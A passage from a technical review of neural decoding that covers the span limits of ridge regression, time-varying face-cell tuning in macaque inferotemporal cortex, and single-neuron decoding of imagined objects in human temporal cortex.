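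$$\hat y_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^{(k)}\, y_{ik} .$$

The full prediction is then no longer a single weighted sum of whole latents, and it can leave the span.

Suppose a latent vector records whether a picture contains fur, feathers and a face, and three neurons each track a different one of these features. The training images are a cat, (1, 0, 1), and a bird, (0, 1, 1). The test image is a fur hat, (1, 0, 0). Ridge regression with a very small penalty predicts about (0.67, −0.33, 0.33), which gives the hat a face value of 0.33 instead of 0. If the analyst instead predicts each feature from the neuron whose responses match it across the training images, the result is (1, 0, 0).

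Selection works here because each feature was present in at least one training image, even though no image had fur without a face. It wouldn't work in the earlier example, where the third feature was always zero. It also needs enough images to find the right neurons, since a match across two images could easily be a coincidence.

"Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse" (Kamitani Lab, TMLR, 2026) traces the approach to a 2008 fMRI study by Miyawaki and colleagues, who trained on 400 random patterns of 10 by 10 black and white squares, decoded small patches separately, and could then reconstruct crosses and letters. But 400 random patterns almost certainly span all 100 dimensions of such images, so the span would not have confined ridge regression in that study either.

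To find out when selection pays off, Otsuka and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which each latent dimension depends on only a fraction $a$ of the inputs. Their filter keeps the inputs that correlate best with that dimension and fits ridge regression to them. A relevant input that the filter misses acts as extra noise. If the signal has a variance of 1, the noise a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the filter finds a share $\pi$ of the relevant inputs, the effective noise variance is

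$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}^2 = 1 - \pi + \sigma^2 .$$

In their equations, the benefit of selecting inputs depends strongly on $a$, the fraction of inputs that matter. With one training image for every five dimensions and very little noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), always predicting the mean gives an error of 1.01, and ordinary ridge regression gives about 0.81. If only 1% of inputs matter, keeping the top 2% finds about 97% of them and reduces the error to about 0.04. If 8% matter, even the best cut-off only reduces the error to about 0.75.

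On Deeprecon, selection reduced the error only modestly with VGG19 features, most likely because of noise. The team estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in a single showing was about five times that of the signal. In the idealised model, this makes the noise variance 25 and the total variance 26, so even a perfect map would reduce the error by less than 4%. The comparison is loose because the model adds noise to the latents, while in a real experiment the noise is in the brain responses, and because the team averaged the test responses over repeated showings.

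With CLIP features, selection did no better than ordinary ridge regression. A unit in a middle layer of VGG19 responds to a particular pattern in a particular part of the image, so a small group of voxels may be enough to predict it. CLIP tends to spread information over many dimensions, and each probably depends on a large share of the voxels. Rotating the latents would leave the ridge scores unchanged but could destroy the sparse structure that selection relies on. The team also used fixed penalties rather than tuning them for each method, which could matter when the differences are this small.

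Selection might work better with spikes, at least for some targets. A V1 electrode responds to a small patch of the image, and the finer layers of VDVAE describe local detail, so a few electrodes might be enough to predict each latent dimension.

Switching to a nonlinear decoder does not reliably remove this limit. Otsuka and colleagues point out that under some training conditions neural networks behave like kernel regression, so their predictions also stay in the span. Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that nonlinear decoders may be more prone to collapse than linear ones, because they can fit the training data more closely.

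### Data scale in the monkey studies

The data scale is the number of training images divided by the number of latent dimensions. When it is below 1, the training latents cannot span the whole space. The first 31 of VDVAE's 75 layers, which Ozcelik and VanRullen used, have 91,168 dimensions in total. The table assumes the same size for the monkeys' VDVAE latents. Its last column gives the most dimensions that the predictions can span, which is the number of images, inputs or latent dimensions, whichever is smallest.

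| Decoder and target | Training images | Latent dimensions | Data scale | Neural inputs | Most dimensions spanned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM160, CLIP | 8,640 | 1,024 | 8.4 | 12,288 | 1,024 |
| Monkey F, CLIP | 22,248 | 1,024 | 21.7 | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| BM160, VDVAE | 8,640 | 91,168 | 0.09 | 12,288 | 8,640 |
| Monkey F, VDVAE | 22,248 | 91,168 | 0.24 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Brain-Diffuser, VDVAE | 8,859 | 91,168 | 0.10 | 15,724 | 8,859 |
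| Brain-Diffuser, CLIP image | 8,859 | 197,376 | 0.04 | 15,724 | 8,859 |

The training images probably span the whole space of the monkeys' CLIP embeddings, in which case the best possible prediction has no error. But CLIP targets vary widely. Brain-Diffuser predicts 257 vectors per image, so its data scale is about 200 times lower than BM160's.

The monkeys' VDVAE predictions can span at most about a tenth of the latent dimensions. For monkey F, the neural inputs set this limit, so more photographs would not raise it. Images vary much more along some directions than others, and the training images will tend to cover the important ones first, so missing nine tenths of the dimensions doesn't mean losing nine tenths of the visual information. The best-prediction diagnostic would show how much is missing, using only the photographs.

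### Many images, few clusters

Clustered training images can make ridge predictions fail even when the data scale is above 1. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, ridge maps trained on 500,000 examples from a few clusters never identified a new cluster. The team scattered the examples around randomly drawn centres, and there were enough of them for the training latents to span the whole space. The ridge formula would allow a prediction anywhere in that space, so the failure must have another cause.

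Noise in the neural activity can make the best linear map shrink some latent dimensions much more than others. Suppose the training examples form two clusters centred at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction around each centre. Two neurons each encode one latent dimension, with a noise variance of 10. The latents have a total variance of 101 along the first dimension, so with unlimited data the best linear map multiplies the first neuron's activity by 101/(101 + 10) = 0.91. It multiplies the second neuron's activity by 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09, because that activity was mostly noise during training.

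An image at the centre of a new cluster, (6, 8), then decodes on average to about (5.5, 0.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the old centre at (10, 0) and only 0.70 to the new one. More training images wouldn't help, since the example already assumes an unlimited number. Reducing the noise variance from 10 to 0.1 would help, because it raises the second factor to 0.91. But cleaner recordings can't help along a direction in which the training latents don't vary at all.

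The best-prediction diagnostic doesn't detect this failure because the training latents span the whole plane, which makes the unavoidable error zero. Otsuka and colleagues also recommend the diagnostic for clustered image sets, but it can reveal a problem only if the training latents don't span the whole latent space. For CLIP embeddings and thousands of images, a better version would project the test latents only onto directions in which the training latents vary clearly more than the noise.

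More varied training images help. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, the number of clusters needed to identify a new cluster more than half the time grew linearly with the number of latent dimensions. Spreading out the examples within each cluster also helped.

The training clusters only need to cover the directions of the latent space, because a linear map can combine directions it has learned separately. The centres of $C$ clusters can vary along at most $C-1$ directions, so the number of clusters needed grows roughly linearly with the number of latent dimensions. If the clusters had to fill the space densely, the number would grow exponentially. With ten positions along each axis, three dimensions would already take 1,000 clusters.

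By this measure, TVSD looks much better than NSD. It has 1,854 object concepts for 1,024 CLIP dimensions, while NSD has about 40 clusters for a far larger target. At 12 images per concept, BM160's training set would cover 720 concepts, somewhat fewer than the CLIP dimensions. But these counts are too optimistic, because the simulated centres were independent and object concepts are not. Cats and dogs lie close together in CLIP space, so a hundred kinds of animal may add far fewer than a hundred useful directions.

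### Decoding an unfamiliar neural state

For any neural response, a ridge decoder trained on photographs predicts a weighted sum of those photographs' latents. If a map trained only on face latents receives the response to a teapot, it returns a weighted sum of face latents, which a face generator turns into a face. Likewise, if someone imagines an abstract pattern and the decoded picture shows a landscape, the landscape is poor evidence of what the person imagined, and the pattern's absence is no evidence that the neurons failed to represent it.

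Two simple checks would make such pictures easier to interpret. One is to list the training photographs with the largest weights in $m$, which would show what the prediction consists of. The other is to compare the new response with the training responses before decoding it. In the example with neurons A and B, the unfamiliar image drove neuron A to 1.4, although its activity had never exceeded 1 in training. A response outside the training range is a warning that the decoded picture may be wrong. The picture can still be wrong when the response is within that range, because an unfamiliar feature can produce an ordinary firing rate.

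## Face neurons whose tuning changes during a single response

A linear map assumes that a neuron's firing rate means the same thing for every kind of image and, unless the analyst separates the time bins, throughout the response. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues show that both assumptions fail for many neurons in the macaque face patches. When a monkey sees a face, these neurons start with roughly the axis they use for objects, then switch to a different one after about 100 ms.

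According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the project began with the question of whether a model fitted only to non-face objects can predict how a face cell responds to faces. If it can, face cells may share a general code with the rest of IT; otherwise, they may have a special code for faces.

### One neuron, two axes

The team recorded from the face patches ML and AM in three monkeys, using Neuropixels probes, thin shafts that record from 384 contacts at a time. Monkey A saw 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects, each for 150 ms. The other two monkeys saw the same objects, but one saw 2,000 faces and the other 1,050. The main results come from one session in monkey A's ML patch and cover 151 of the 563 units recorded. The team kept only units that preferred faces and whose fits predicted responses to new images of both faces and objects.

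To describe the images, Shi and colleagues took the 4,096 activations in fc6, a late layer of the classifier AlexNet, and reduced them by PCA to 60 numbers. They then fitted the axis code separately for the two kinds of image:

$$r = \mathbf{c}_{\text{obj}}\cdot\mathbf{f} + b_{\text{obj}} \quad\text{(objects)}, \qquad r = \mathbf{c}_{\text{face}}\cdot\mathbf{f} + b_{\text{face}} \quad\text{(faces)} .$$

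Here $r$ is the neuron's average firing rate from 50 to 220 ms, and $\mathbf{f}$ holds the image's 60 numbers. A neuron with a single fixed axis should have the same weights in both equations, apart from noise.

Across neurons, face and object weights were only weakly correlated, at 0.16 on the first component and −0.07 on the second. The object axes mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. In one neuron the two axes pointed in opposite directions, although each explained more than half the variance for its own kind of image. In cross-prediction tests, neither axis explained any of the variance in responses to the other category.

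Cross-prediction can fail even if the neuron has a fixed code. The 60 components capture 81% of fc6's variance across the objects but only 62% across the faces, and a regression may extrapolate badly to images unlike those it was fitted on. As a control, the team repeated the analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in fc6, which each have a single axis by construction. The units' face and object axes were correlated, so these problems alone don't explain the mismatch.

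This control doesn't rule out that a real neuron responds in a fixed way to features AlexNet doesn't represent. The time course is better evidence because the images and the 60 numbers stay the same throughout, so a fixed response to missing features can't easily explain why the axes first agree and then disagree.

### The switch at about 100 ms

Shi and colleagues refitted both axes in a sliding 20 ms window. The object axis settled by 60 ms and changed little afterward. Between 50 and 100 ms, the face axis pointed in a similar direction to the object axis, and the population's response to faces peaked at 93 ms. After 100 ms, the correlation between the axes became negative, and the face axis did not settle until 118 ms. In the plane of the first two components, the face axis reversed in 62% of ML cells. The change across the population took less than 20 ms. In AM, the change came somewhat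 later, and the face axis reversed in 57% of cells.

The late axis differs from the early one by more than a change of sign. In a second 60-dimensional space, built from faces alone, the weights on the first few components reversed, while those on components 6 to 60 were no longer positively correlated with the earlier weights. One neuron became sensitive to a direction from close-set eyes and a sharp chin to wide-set eyes and a round chin. The team also needed 91 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in the population's response to faces at 120–140 ms, compared with 79 at 80–100 ms. Noise could also produce that increase, so the change in weights is more convincing evidence.

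A reversal could arise without any change in tuning if weaker responses came later. The faces that drive a neuron best would then produce an early burst that faded before the response to other faces peaked. To test this, the team fitted the axes using only the half of the faces that drove each neuron best early on. The early and late axes were still negatively correlated.

Strong firing doesn't explain the switch either. The 100 most effective objects evoked an average response 1.29 times as large as the 100 least effective faces did, but only the faces triggered the switch.

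The cause of the switch is less certain. Shi and colleagues argue that feedback from AM can't be responsible, because ML switches first, and that local connections probably are. They also trained a recurrent network of 100 units to reverse its tuning, which it does through inhibition between units. Because the network was trained to produce the reversal, it shows only that such a circuit is possible. In *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026), Tsao says the team doesn't have "clinching evidence" for a local mechanism.

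Neurons outside the face patches often changed axis for their preferred images too, though more weakly and less consistently. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found another change over time. They used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one for textures and one for whole objects. Neurons in posterior IT responded more to the textures at first and more to the objects later. This is weaker evidence of a change in tuning, because the two sets of pictures may take different amounts of time to process.

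### Early and late pictures of the same face

The late code appears to carry more information about which face the monkey is seeing. Shi and colleagues pooled 332 ML and 154 AM cells and fitted linear decoders to the 512 latents of a VAE. One decoder used activity from 50 to 100 ms, another used activity from 120 to 170 ms, and a third used 25 ms from the early phase and 25 ms from the late phase. These windows were 20 ms later for AM cells. Every decoder received two 25 ms bins per cell, so all three had the same number of inputs.

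The late and combined decoders gave reasonable likenesses, and the early one did worse. Reconstruction failed completely with the early decoder on late activity or the late decoder on early activity.

To score the pictures, the team passed each face through the VAE without any brain data, then used a face-recognition network to judge which decoder's picture was closest to the VAE's output. With few cells, the early decoder's picture was closest most often. With many cells, the late and combined decoders did better. The team's explanation is that early tuning is concentrated on a few features that vary a lot between faces, which are the most useful ones to know if only a few can be read. Adding cells then provides little new information from early tuning but continues to provide it from late tuning, which is more varied. A simulation with early tuning to 5 dimensions and late tuning to 60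 reproduced the crossover.

The score only ranks the decoders against one another, so a top-ranked picture could still be a poor likeness. The team describes training on 1,425 faces and testing on 100, but compared the decoders on all 1,525. Unless it rotated the held-out faces, most of the comparison used faces the decoders had been trained on.

A separate experiment avoids both problems because it didn't use reconstruction. It used 2,000 faces generated in the shape-and-appearance space from 2017, with the ten most prominent dimensions restricted to five fixed settings. Responses to different faces still became easier to tell apart later in the response, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the features whose tuning reversed.

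Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as going from detecting a face to identifying it. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports a similar order in people, with neurons distinguishing faces from places before they distinguished one face from another. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved in the monkey study, told The Transmitter that the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. The decoding results can't exclude this, because the monkeys only had to look at a spot and never reported what they saw.

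### The case for one general code

In 2023 Kasper Vinken and colleagues argued that face cells use a general object code, because responses to non-face objects were enough to predict how strongly a site prefers faces. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues extended the argument to objects in which people see a face, such as a belt whose holes look like eyes. They fitted linear maps from an object-trained network to each site's responses to 140 pictures without a real or illusory face. These maps predicted how much more a site would respond to illusory faces than to similar objects, with a correlation of 0.71 in central IT and 0.76 in anterior IT.

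Shown on their own, the parts that looked like eyes produced about three quarters of this preference, although people saw hardly any face in them. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that, in human fMRI, models of the face area stayed face-selective even when their training images contained no faces.

These findings are compatible with the switch, because it is easier to predict that a neuron prefers faces than to predict which faces it prefers. Suppose that images differ in a single feature $f$ and that a neuron responds as follows:

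| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature $f$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Actual response | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Predicted from objects | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The line fitted to the objects is $4 + f$. It correctly predicts an average response of 7 to the faces, and therefore also predicts the neuron's preference for faces. But it ranks the faces in reverse order. Its $R^2$ on them is −3, whereas always predicting the average face response would give 0.

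A line fitted to all six pictures also looks good, with a slope of 0.86 and 73% of the variance explained, but it still ranks the faces in reverse order. Its good fit comes mostly from the difference between the two groups.

Shahab Bakhtiari, another outside researcher, told The Transmitter that the two theories concern the same thing at different times. That fits the early agreement between the axes, but timing can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues averaged over 150 ms from the start of the response, which should include both phases, and Shi and colleagues found mismatched axes when they averaged over 170 ms. The difference in what the teams tried to predict probably matters more.

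The new data support a general code for roughly the first 50 ms of the response, but are evidence against face cells using that code to distinguish individual faces later.

Illusory faces could provide a further test. Shi and colleagues measured the switch for single images by correlating the population's response at 60–80 ms with its response at 100–120 ms. They found the switch reliably for human and monkey faces, less consistently for dogs and only weakly for illusory faces. Tsao predicts that the switch will occur when an animal sees the illusory face as a face. Testing this would require monkeys trained to report what they see.

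### Familiar faces change the late code again

Even among faces, the late code depends on what the monkey has seen before. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, Liang She, Tsao and colleagues showed monkeys 36 familiar monkey faces mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The familiar faces were of animals the monkeys knew or had seen daily in pictures and videos for at least a month.

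An axis fitted to only 36 faces is noisy, so the team fitted one axis to the 36 familiar faces and another to 36 unfamiliar faces, then compared both with an axis fitted to the remaining unfamiliar faces. At first, both matched it about equally well. In AM, the familiar axis diverged from it after 105 ms, and a face patch in the neighbouring perirhinal cortex showed the same effect later. A decoder trained on late responses to unfamiliar faces did poorly on familiar ones.

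A general drop in firing can't explain the change in tuning, because it would preserve the order of a neuron's preferred faces. Low-contrast faces, which should reduce firing in this way, didn't alter the axes. The axes in AM still diverged when the team silenced the perirhinal patch with a drug, so their divergence doesn't depend on feedback from that patch.

Decoding datasets can also mix familiar and unfamiliar images. In TVSD, the repeated test images became more familiar than the training images. Any effect on the decoders may be small, though, because 30 brief showings are far less exposure than a month of daily viewing.

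### What a time-averaged fit hides

Averaging over time can hide a feature that affects a neuron throughout its response. Suppose that two numbers describe a face, a broad feature $f$ and a finer one $g$. A neuron fires at a rate of $10 + 2f$ early on and $6 - 2f + 2g$ later. If the two periods are equally long, its average response is

$$\tfrac12\big[(10 + 2f) + (6 - 2f + 2g)\big] = 8 + g .$$

Without noise, a regression on the averages predicts new averages perfectly. Its weight on $f$ is zero, so the neuron appears not to respond to $f$, although $f$ changes its firing in both periods. In practice the weights will rarely cancel exactly, and the remaining weight depends on the analyst's choice of window.

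The same neuron shows why a decoder from one time window fails in another. In the early period, $(r - 10)/2$ recovers $f$ exactly. For a face with $f = 1$ and $g = 0$, the late rate is 4, so the early decoder returns −3 instead of 1. Correcting for the lower average rate only raises the result to −1.

Several of the studies above used windows that include both phases. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 ms, and Dado and colleagues averaged IT activity from 75 to 175 ms. Their fits still predict those averages, but the axis fitted to a neuron that switches tuning may blend the axes of the two phases. Temporal attention doesn't fully solve this problem, because its weights are never negative, so it can't subtract one phase from the other.

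Fei and colleagues kept the time bins separate but fitted one map to all their photographs, which mostly show objects. The pictures they made for electrodes at the front of IT looked like faces. A face cell's object axis points towards faces, so one would expect such pictures from a fit to objects, and they give little evidence about which faces the neuron prefers.

To check whether a neuron's code changes during a response, an analyst can fit the early and late parts separately and compare the weights. For a decoder, using one time bin before the switch and one after it only doubles the number of inputs, whereas using one input per millisecond would risk overfitting. Fitting each image category separately and testing each fit on the other categories shows whether the code also depends on the kind of image. This test needs a baseline from new images of the same category, because a neuron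 that is too noisy to predict will score poorly both within and across categories.

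## Imagined objects read out from neurons in the human temporal lobe

Monkeys cannot be told to imagine an object, so recordings of single neurons during deliberate imagination have to come from people. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (Science, April 2026), Varun Wadia, Doris Tsao, Ueli Rutishauser and colleagues recorded from the ventral temporal cortex (VTC), the human counterpart of the monkey's IT. Their subjects were patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The team fitted an axis to each neuron's responses while the patients looked at objects, then tested whether the same axis predicted the neuron's firing when the patients imagined some of those objects.

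About 80% of the visually responsive neurons had an axis code, and about 40% of these axis-tuned neurons showed the same code during imagery. *How we imagine* (Wadia, 2024) describes an earlier stage of the project in detail, with 12 patients instead of the final 16.

### Axes for 500 objects

The patients saw 500 greyscale pictures of objects without backgrounds, four times each for 250 ms. Wadia described each picture by AlexNet's fc6 activations, reduced by PCA to 50 numbers. A neuron's preferred axis was its spike-triggered average,

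$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\mathbf{f}_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the response to picture $i$, $\bar r$ the average response and $\mathbf{f}_i$ the picture's 50 numbers. A neuron counted as axis-tuned if its firing rate followed the projection on this axis more closely than in 99% of shuffled data sets. In the thesis, 218 of 384 responsive neurons passed, or 57%.

Neurons from new patients can't explain the rise from 57% to 80%. Even if every added neuron had been tuned, the team would have needed at least 830 responsive neurons to reach 80%. *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (The Public's Radio) reports that the team recorded more than 700 neurons, and the Simons Foundation reports nearly 1,000. The team therefore probably changed its analysis or its criterion, and the percentage depends a good deal on such choices.

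The axis explained much more of the variance in firing than the object's category did. One neuron looked selective for a category but also fired strongly to a few objects outside it. No label covered all the objects that drove it strongly, but they all had high projections on its axis. Wang and Ponce describe the same puzzle in monkeys, where one neuron may respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Several other object classifiers predicted the neurons' firing about as well as AlexNet did, but PCA on the pixels did worse.

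Wadia also reports that responses did not change along an axis at right angles to the preferred one. For the 500 pictures used to compute the axis, part of this result is guaranteed. If $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{s}$, then

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 0 ,$$

so the firing rate has no linear trend along $\mathbf{v}$, even if the responses are random. A bell-shaped curve could still have appeared, so the flat tuning does count against an exemplar code. Testing for a linear trend requires new pictures.

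To reconstruct viewed objects, Wadia decoded the 50 features with the same leave-one-out regression that Chang and Tsao had used for faces. The "reconstruction" was the closest match among 17,856 other pictures, none of which the patients had seen, rather than a generated image. This method can't add made-up detail, but it returns a sharp picture of a real object even when the prediction is poor.

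The thesis scores each match by dividing its distance from the original by that of the best available match. A perfect choice scores 1, and 437 of the 500 objects scored below 4. These scores need a baseline from random picks, which might also score below 4. If the pictures formed a round cloud in 50 dimensions, a random pick would typically score about 1.5, and in 10 dimensions it would score about 3. A separate test provides better evidence, because the decoded features identified the right object among many distractors more often than chance.

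### Pictures made for one neuron

The team also generated pictures from a neuron's axis and showed them to the same patient. Fei and colleagues' preferred images have not yet been tested this way. The team computed the axes from a morning session, then chose evenly spaced points along the preferred axis and along the orthogonal direction in which the pictures varied most. Some points lay beyond all 500 original photographs. A GAN turned the points into pictures, which the patient saw that afternoon together with the photographs.

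The GAN had learned to turn fc6 activations back into images. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a monkey study that used a generator of this type, explains that such a generator can also produce images that resemble no particular object. The GAN can therefore generate images for points along an axis that don't correspond to any photograph.

One neuron responded most strongly to a T-shirt and least to a helicopter among the original pictures. Its firing rose steadily as synthetic pictures moved along its preferred axis, and the most extreme of these produced a stronger response than any of the originals. Pictures that varied along the other axis all produced nearly the same response.

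Predicting responses to synthetic pictures is a harder test for a linear model than predicting responses to held-out photographs, which come from the same range as the training photographs. Suppose the photographs have projections between 0 and 2. One neuron fires at a rate of $5 + 3p$, where $p$ is the projection, and another at $12 - (p - 2.5)^2$. At projections of 0, 1 and 2, the first gives 5, 8 and 11, and the second gives 5.75, 9.75 and 11.75. A straight line would predict both quite well. A synthetic picture with a projection of 4 separates them easily, because the first neuron fires at 17 and the second at 9.75.

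The experimenter can also vary synthetic pictures along one direction at a time, whereas photographs mix features that tend to occur together. The pictures along the second axis also control for the generator's odd style.

The thesis shows this result for an example neuron and doesn't report how many neurons passed the test. The team also matched the morning and afternoon neurons partly by their preferences among the 500 pictures, which favours neurons with stable tuning. The test supports the axis as a direction in the feature space but, like any linear fit, can't show that the brain itself uses AlexNet's features.

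### Axis coding in a second group of patients

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, looked for axis coding in other patients. They recorded single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus. In the VTC they measured high-gamma power, the strength of voltage fluctuations between 70 and 170 Hz, which reflects the average firing of many neurons around a contact. In the fusiform gyrus, a large part of the VTC, 41% of responsive channels on the left and 44% on the right showed axis coding.

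| | Thesis | Published study | Fusiform channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| What is counted | Single neurons | Single neurons | High-gamma power at one contact |
| Pictures | 500 objects without backgrounds, four showings | 500 objects | 500 photographs with backgrounds, mostly one showing |
| Responsive units | 384 of 431 | – | 201 of 278 |
| Axis-coding share of responsive units | 57% | About 80% | 41% left, 44% right |

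The two groups' percentages don't conflict. A contact pools neighbouring neurons, and if two of them have opposite axes, their summed activity stays constant. Cao and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which a model fitted to half the pictures had to predict responses to the other half. Their 41% and 44% describe tuning during viewing and are unrelated to the similar 40% figure for imagery.

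In some patients, Cao and colleagues fitted the axis model to one photo collection and predicted responses to another. The predictions succeeded for 35% of responsive fusiform channels on the left and 50% on the right, which is good evidence that the axes aren't specific to one set of pictures. But the model explained 63% of the variance in the average responsive fusiform channel, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, even though more than half of these channels failed the held-out test. Such uniform scores suggest that the model was flexible enough to fit noise.

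### From seeing to imagining

In the thesis's imagery task, five patients each worked with six to eight of the 500 objects per session. They saw two objects, four times each for 1.5 seconds, then spent 30 seconds on a visual search puzzle. They then closed their eyes and imagined the two objects in turn, switching every five seconds when the experimenter told them to.

Of 92 axis-tuned neurons, 44 were active during imagery. Wadia counted a neuron as active if its firing rose two standard deviations above baseline for any object or differed significantly between objects. A neuron that fires more whenever the eyes are closed could meet the first condition. By the same criterion, 43% of neurons in IT were active, compared with 36% of all 1,019 neurons recorded across the brain, including some in the amygdala and thalamus. The count of active neurons is therefore weak evidence for a visual code.

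The comparison with the viewing axis is much more informative, because the imagery responses weren't used to compute that axis and the algebra therefore doesn't guarantee a flat result at right angles to it. Across the 44 neurons, firing during imagery rose with the imagined object's projection on the viewing axis but showed no such trend along the axis at right angles. *A shared code for perceiving and recalling objects in single neurons* (Wadia, Reed and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that responses during imagery were proportional to the projection.

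The evidence is weaker for individual neurons. The correlation between a neuron's responses to viewed and imagined objects averaged 0.38 and was significant in 21 of the 44 neurons, when about two would be expected by chance. With eight objects, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.62 to be significant, so the test probably missed some neurons that use the same code for viewing and imagining.

To reconstruct imagined objects, the thesis fitted a new linear map to the responses recorded during imagery instead of reusing the viewing decoder. It fitted the map on all but one of the session's objects, predicted five features of the remaining one, and searched the same 17,856 pictures for the closest match. Because there were only five or seven training objects, the span of their features tightly limited what the map could predict. Success would show that the neurons carry information about the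 imagined object, but the map could work even if imagery used a completely different code from vision.

The Simons Foundation describes a more direct test in the published study. The team used the map learned from viewing to pick the imagined object from a bank of pictures. Some picks were identical to the imagined picture, and others were close, such as a different pair of headphones, or a pot instead of a teacup. Since some picks were identical, the bank must have contained those pictures, so it must differ from the thesis's collection of unseen pictures.

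A decoder fitted to viewing responses can misread imagery even when the neuron's axis is the same in both. Suppose a neuron fires at $5 + 4p$ during viewing and at $2 + p$ during imagery, where $p$ is the object's projection onto the axis. An imagined object with a projection of 2 gives a rate of 4, which the viewing decoder reads as $(4 - 5)/4 = -0.25$. The decoder still ranks imagined objects correctly, but it gets their values wrong unless the analyst standardises the imagery responses separately. Another decoder could use the difference in overall rate to tell seeing from imagining. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, note that the team could make this distinction from a small number of VTC neurons, though what drives it is unclear.

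### Imagining or remembering

Earlier fMRI studies trained decoders on seen objects and tested them on imagined ones. *Multivariate cross-classification*, a 2015 review, describes one by Stokes and colleagues, who trained a classifier on brain activity from people seeing the letters X and O, then used it to tell which letter they were imagining. But this result could also occur if different cells within the same voxels responded to seeing and imagining. The single-neuron recordings rule out this explanation for the neurons that kept their axis.

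It is less clear that these neurons are evidence of a generative model, as Wadia and the Simons Foundation propose. The patients had seen every imagined object many times, most recently within the last few minutes. A brain that stored the response to each picture and replayed it on request would give the same results. "Recalling", the word used in the title of the 2025 conference abstract, fits the evidence better than "imagining", the word used in the later paper.

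A generative model should also work for new combinations of features. Patients could imagine an object from a description, such as a teapot with a spiral handle, and then choose the closest match from several drawings. If the axes found during viewing predicted the neurons' responses while the patient imagined the object, before seeing any of the drawings, replay of a stored response would be a poor explanation.

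The neurons might also encode what an object means instead of how it looks. Fleming and Dijkstra report that a visual code explained the imagery responses better than a semantic one, but the two are hard to separate with so few objects. Asking patients to imagine the same cat curled up and stretched out would change the shape while keeping the meaning fixed.

The patients may also have had unusually vivid mental imagery. Four of the five in the thesis completed a questionnaire about the vividness of their mental images, and all four scored in the top range. The fifth was a visual artist.

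### Decodable and used

Even perfect decoding would not show whether the rest of the brain uses the decoded information. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that neural activity represents any information a decoder can extract from it. They argue that successful decoding shows only that the information is available to the experimenter, and that activity represents information only if it carries it in a form the brain itself uses.

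Suppose the activity of two groups of neurons varies with the width of an imagined object, but later brain areas receive signals only from the first group. A linear decoder works equally well on either group. Silencing the second group would make its decoder fail but leave the person's mental image unchanged.

The usual reply is that linear decoders are a special case, because a single neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so a later neuron could find anything a linear decoder finds. Ritchie and colleagues answer that the connections needed for this may not exist. A more modest reply is that decoding is evidence of representation, not proof, and that the evidence is stronger when decoding predicts behaviour. In a 2007 fMRI study, Mark Williams and colleagues could decode object shape from both early visual cortex and a later object area, but only the later area had clearer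 patterns when people answered correctly.

The imagery task in the thesis has no such link to behaviour, because the patients never reported what they imagined on each trial. Even a simple question afterwards, such as which of two similar pairs of headphones they had pictured, would show whether decoding errors coincide with the patients' mistakes.

Cao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the brain uses axis coding during viewing. Axis-coding channels were more strongly synchronised with the hippocampus and amygdala than other VTC channels, and channels with stronger axis coding tended to be more synchronised with the front of the hippocampus (r = 0.32). But shared input from a third area could produce the same pattern. There is also reason not to equate such activity with experience, since The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes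 a preprint in which awareness of an image did not always coincide with the activity that tracks it.

To settle the question, researchers have to change the activity. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues electrically stimulated face-selective sites in a patient's fusiform gyrus, and the faces the patient was looking at appeared to distort. This shows that activity there affects what people see, but it doesn't show that later areas read out that activity along the fitted axes, either in perception or during imagery.

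An experimenter could stimulate the VTC while a patient imagines an object, then ask the patient to choose the closest match from a graded series of pictures. If the brain uses the axis code, pushing the activity along the decoder's axis should shift the choice in the direction the decoder predicts. An equally large push at right angles to that axis should not shift the choice along the series. Current electrodes are too coarse for this because each pulse excites many neurons with different axes. A practical first step would be to measure how stimulating each available site changes the recorded activity, and to test whether the decoder can use those measurements to predict changes in the patient's choice.

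## Language models that predict monkey visual cortex, and what a good fit says about shared geometry

Many of the decoders described so far predict CLIP embeddings, which are learned from images with captions. If a linear map from brain activity to CLIP works well, that might suggest that visual cortex organises images by their meaning in language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on monkeys, which have no language.

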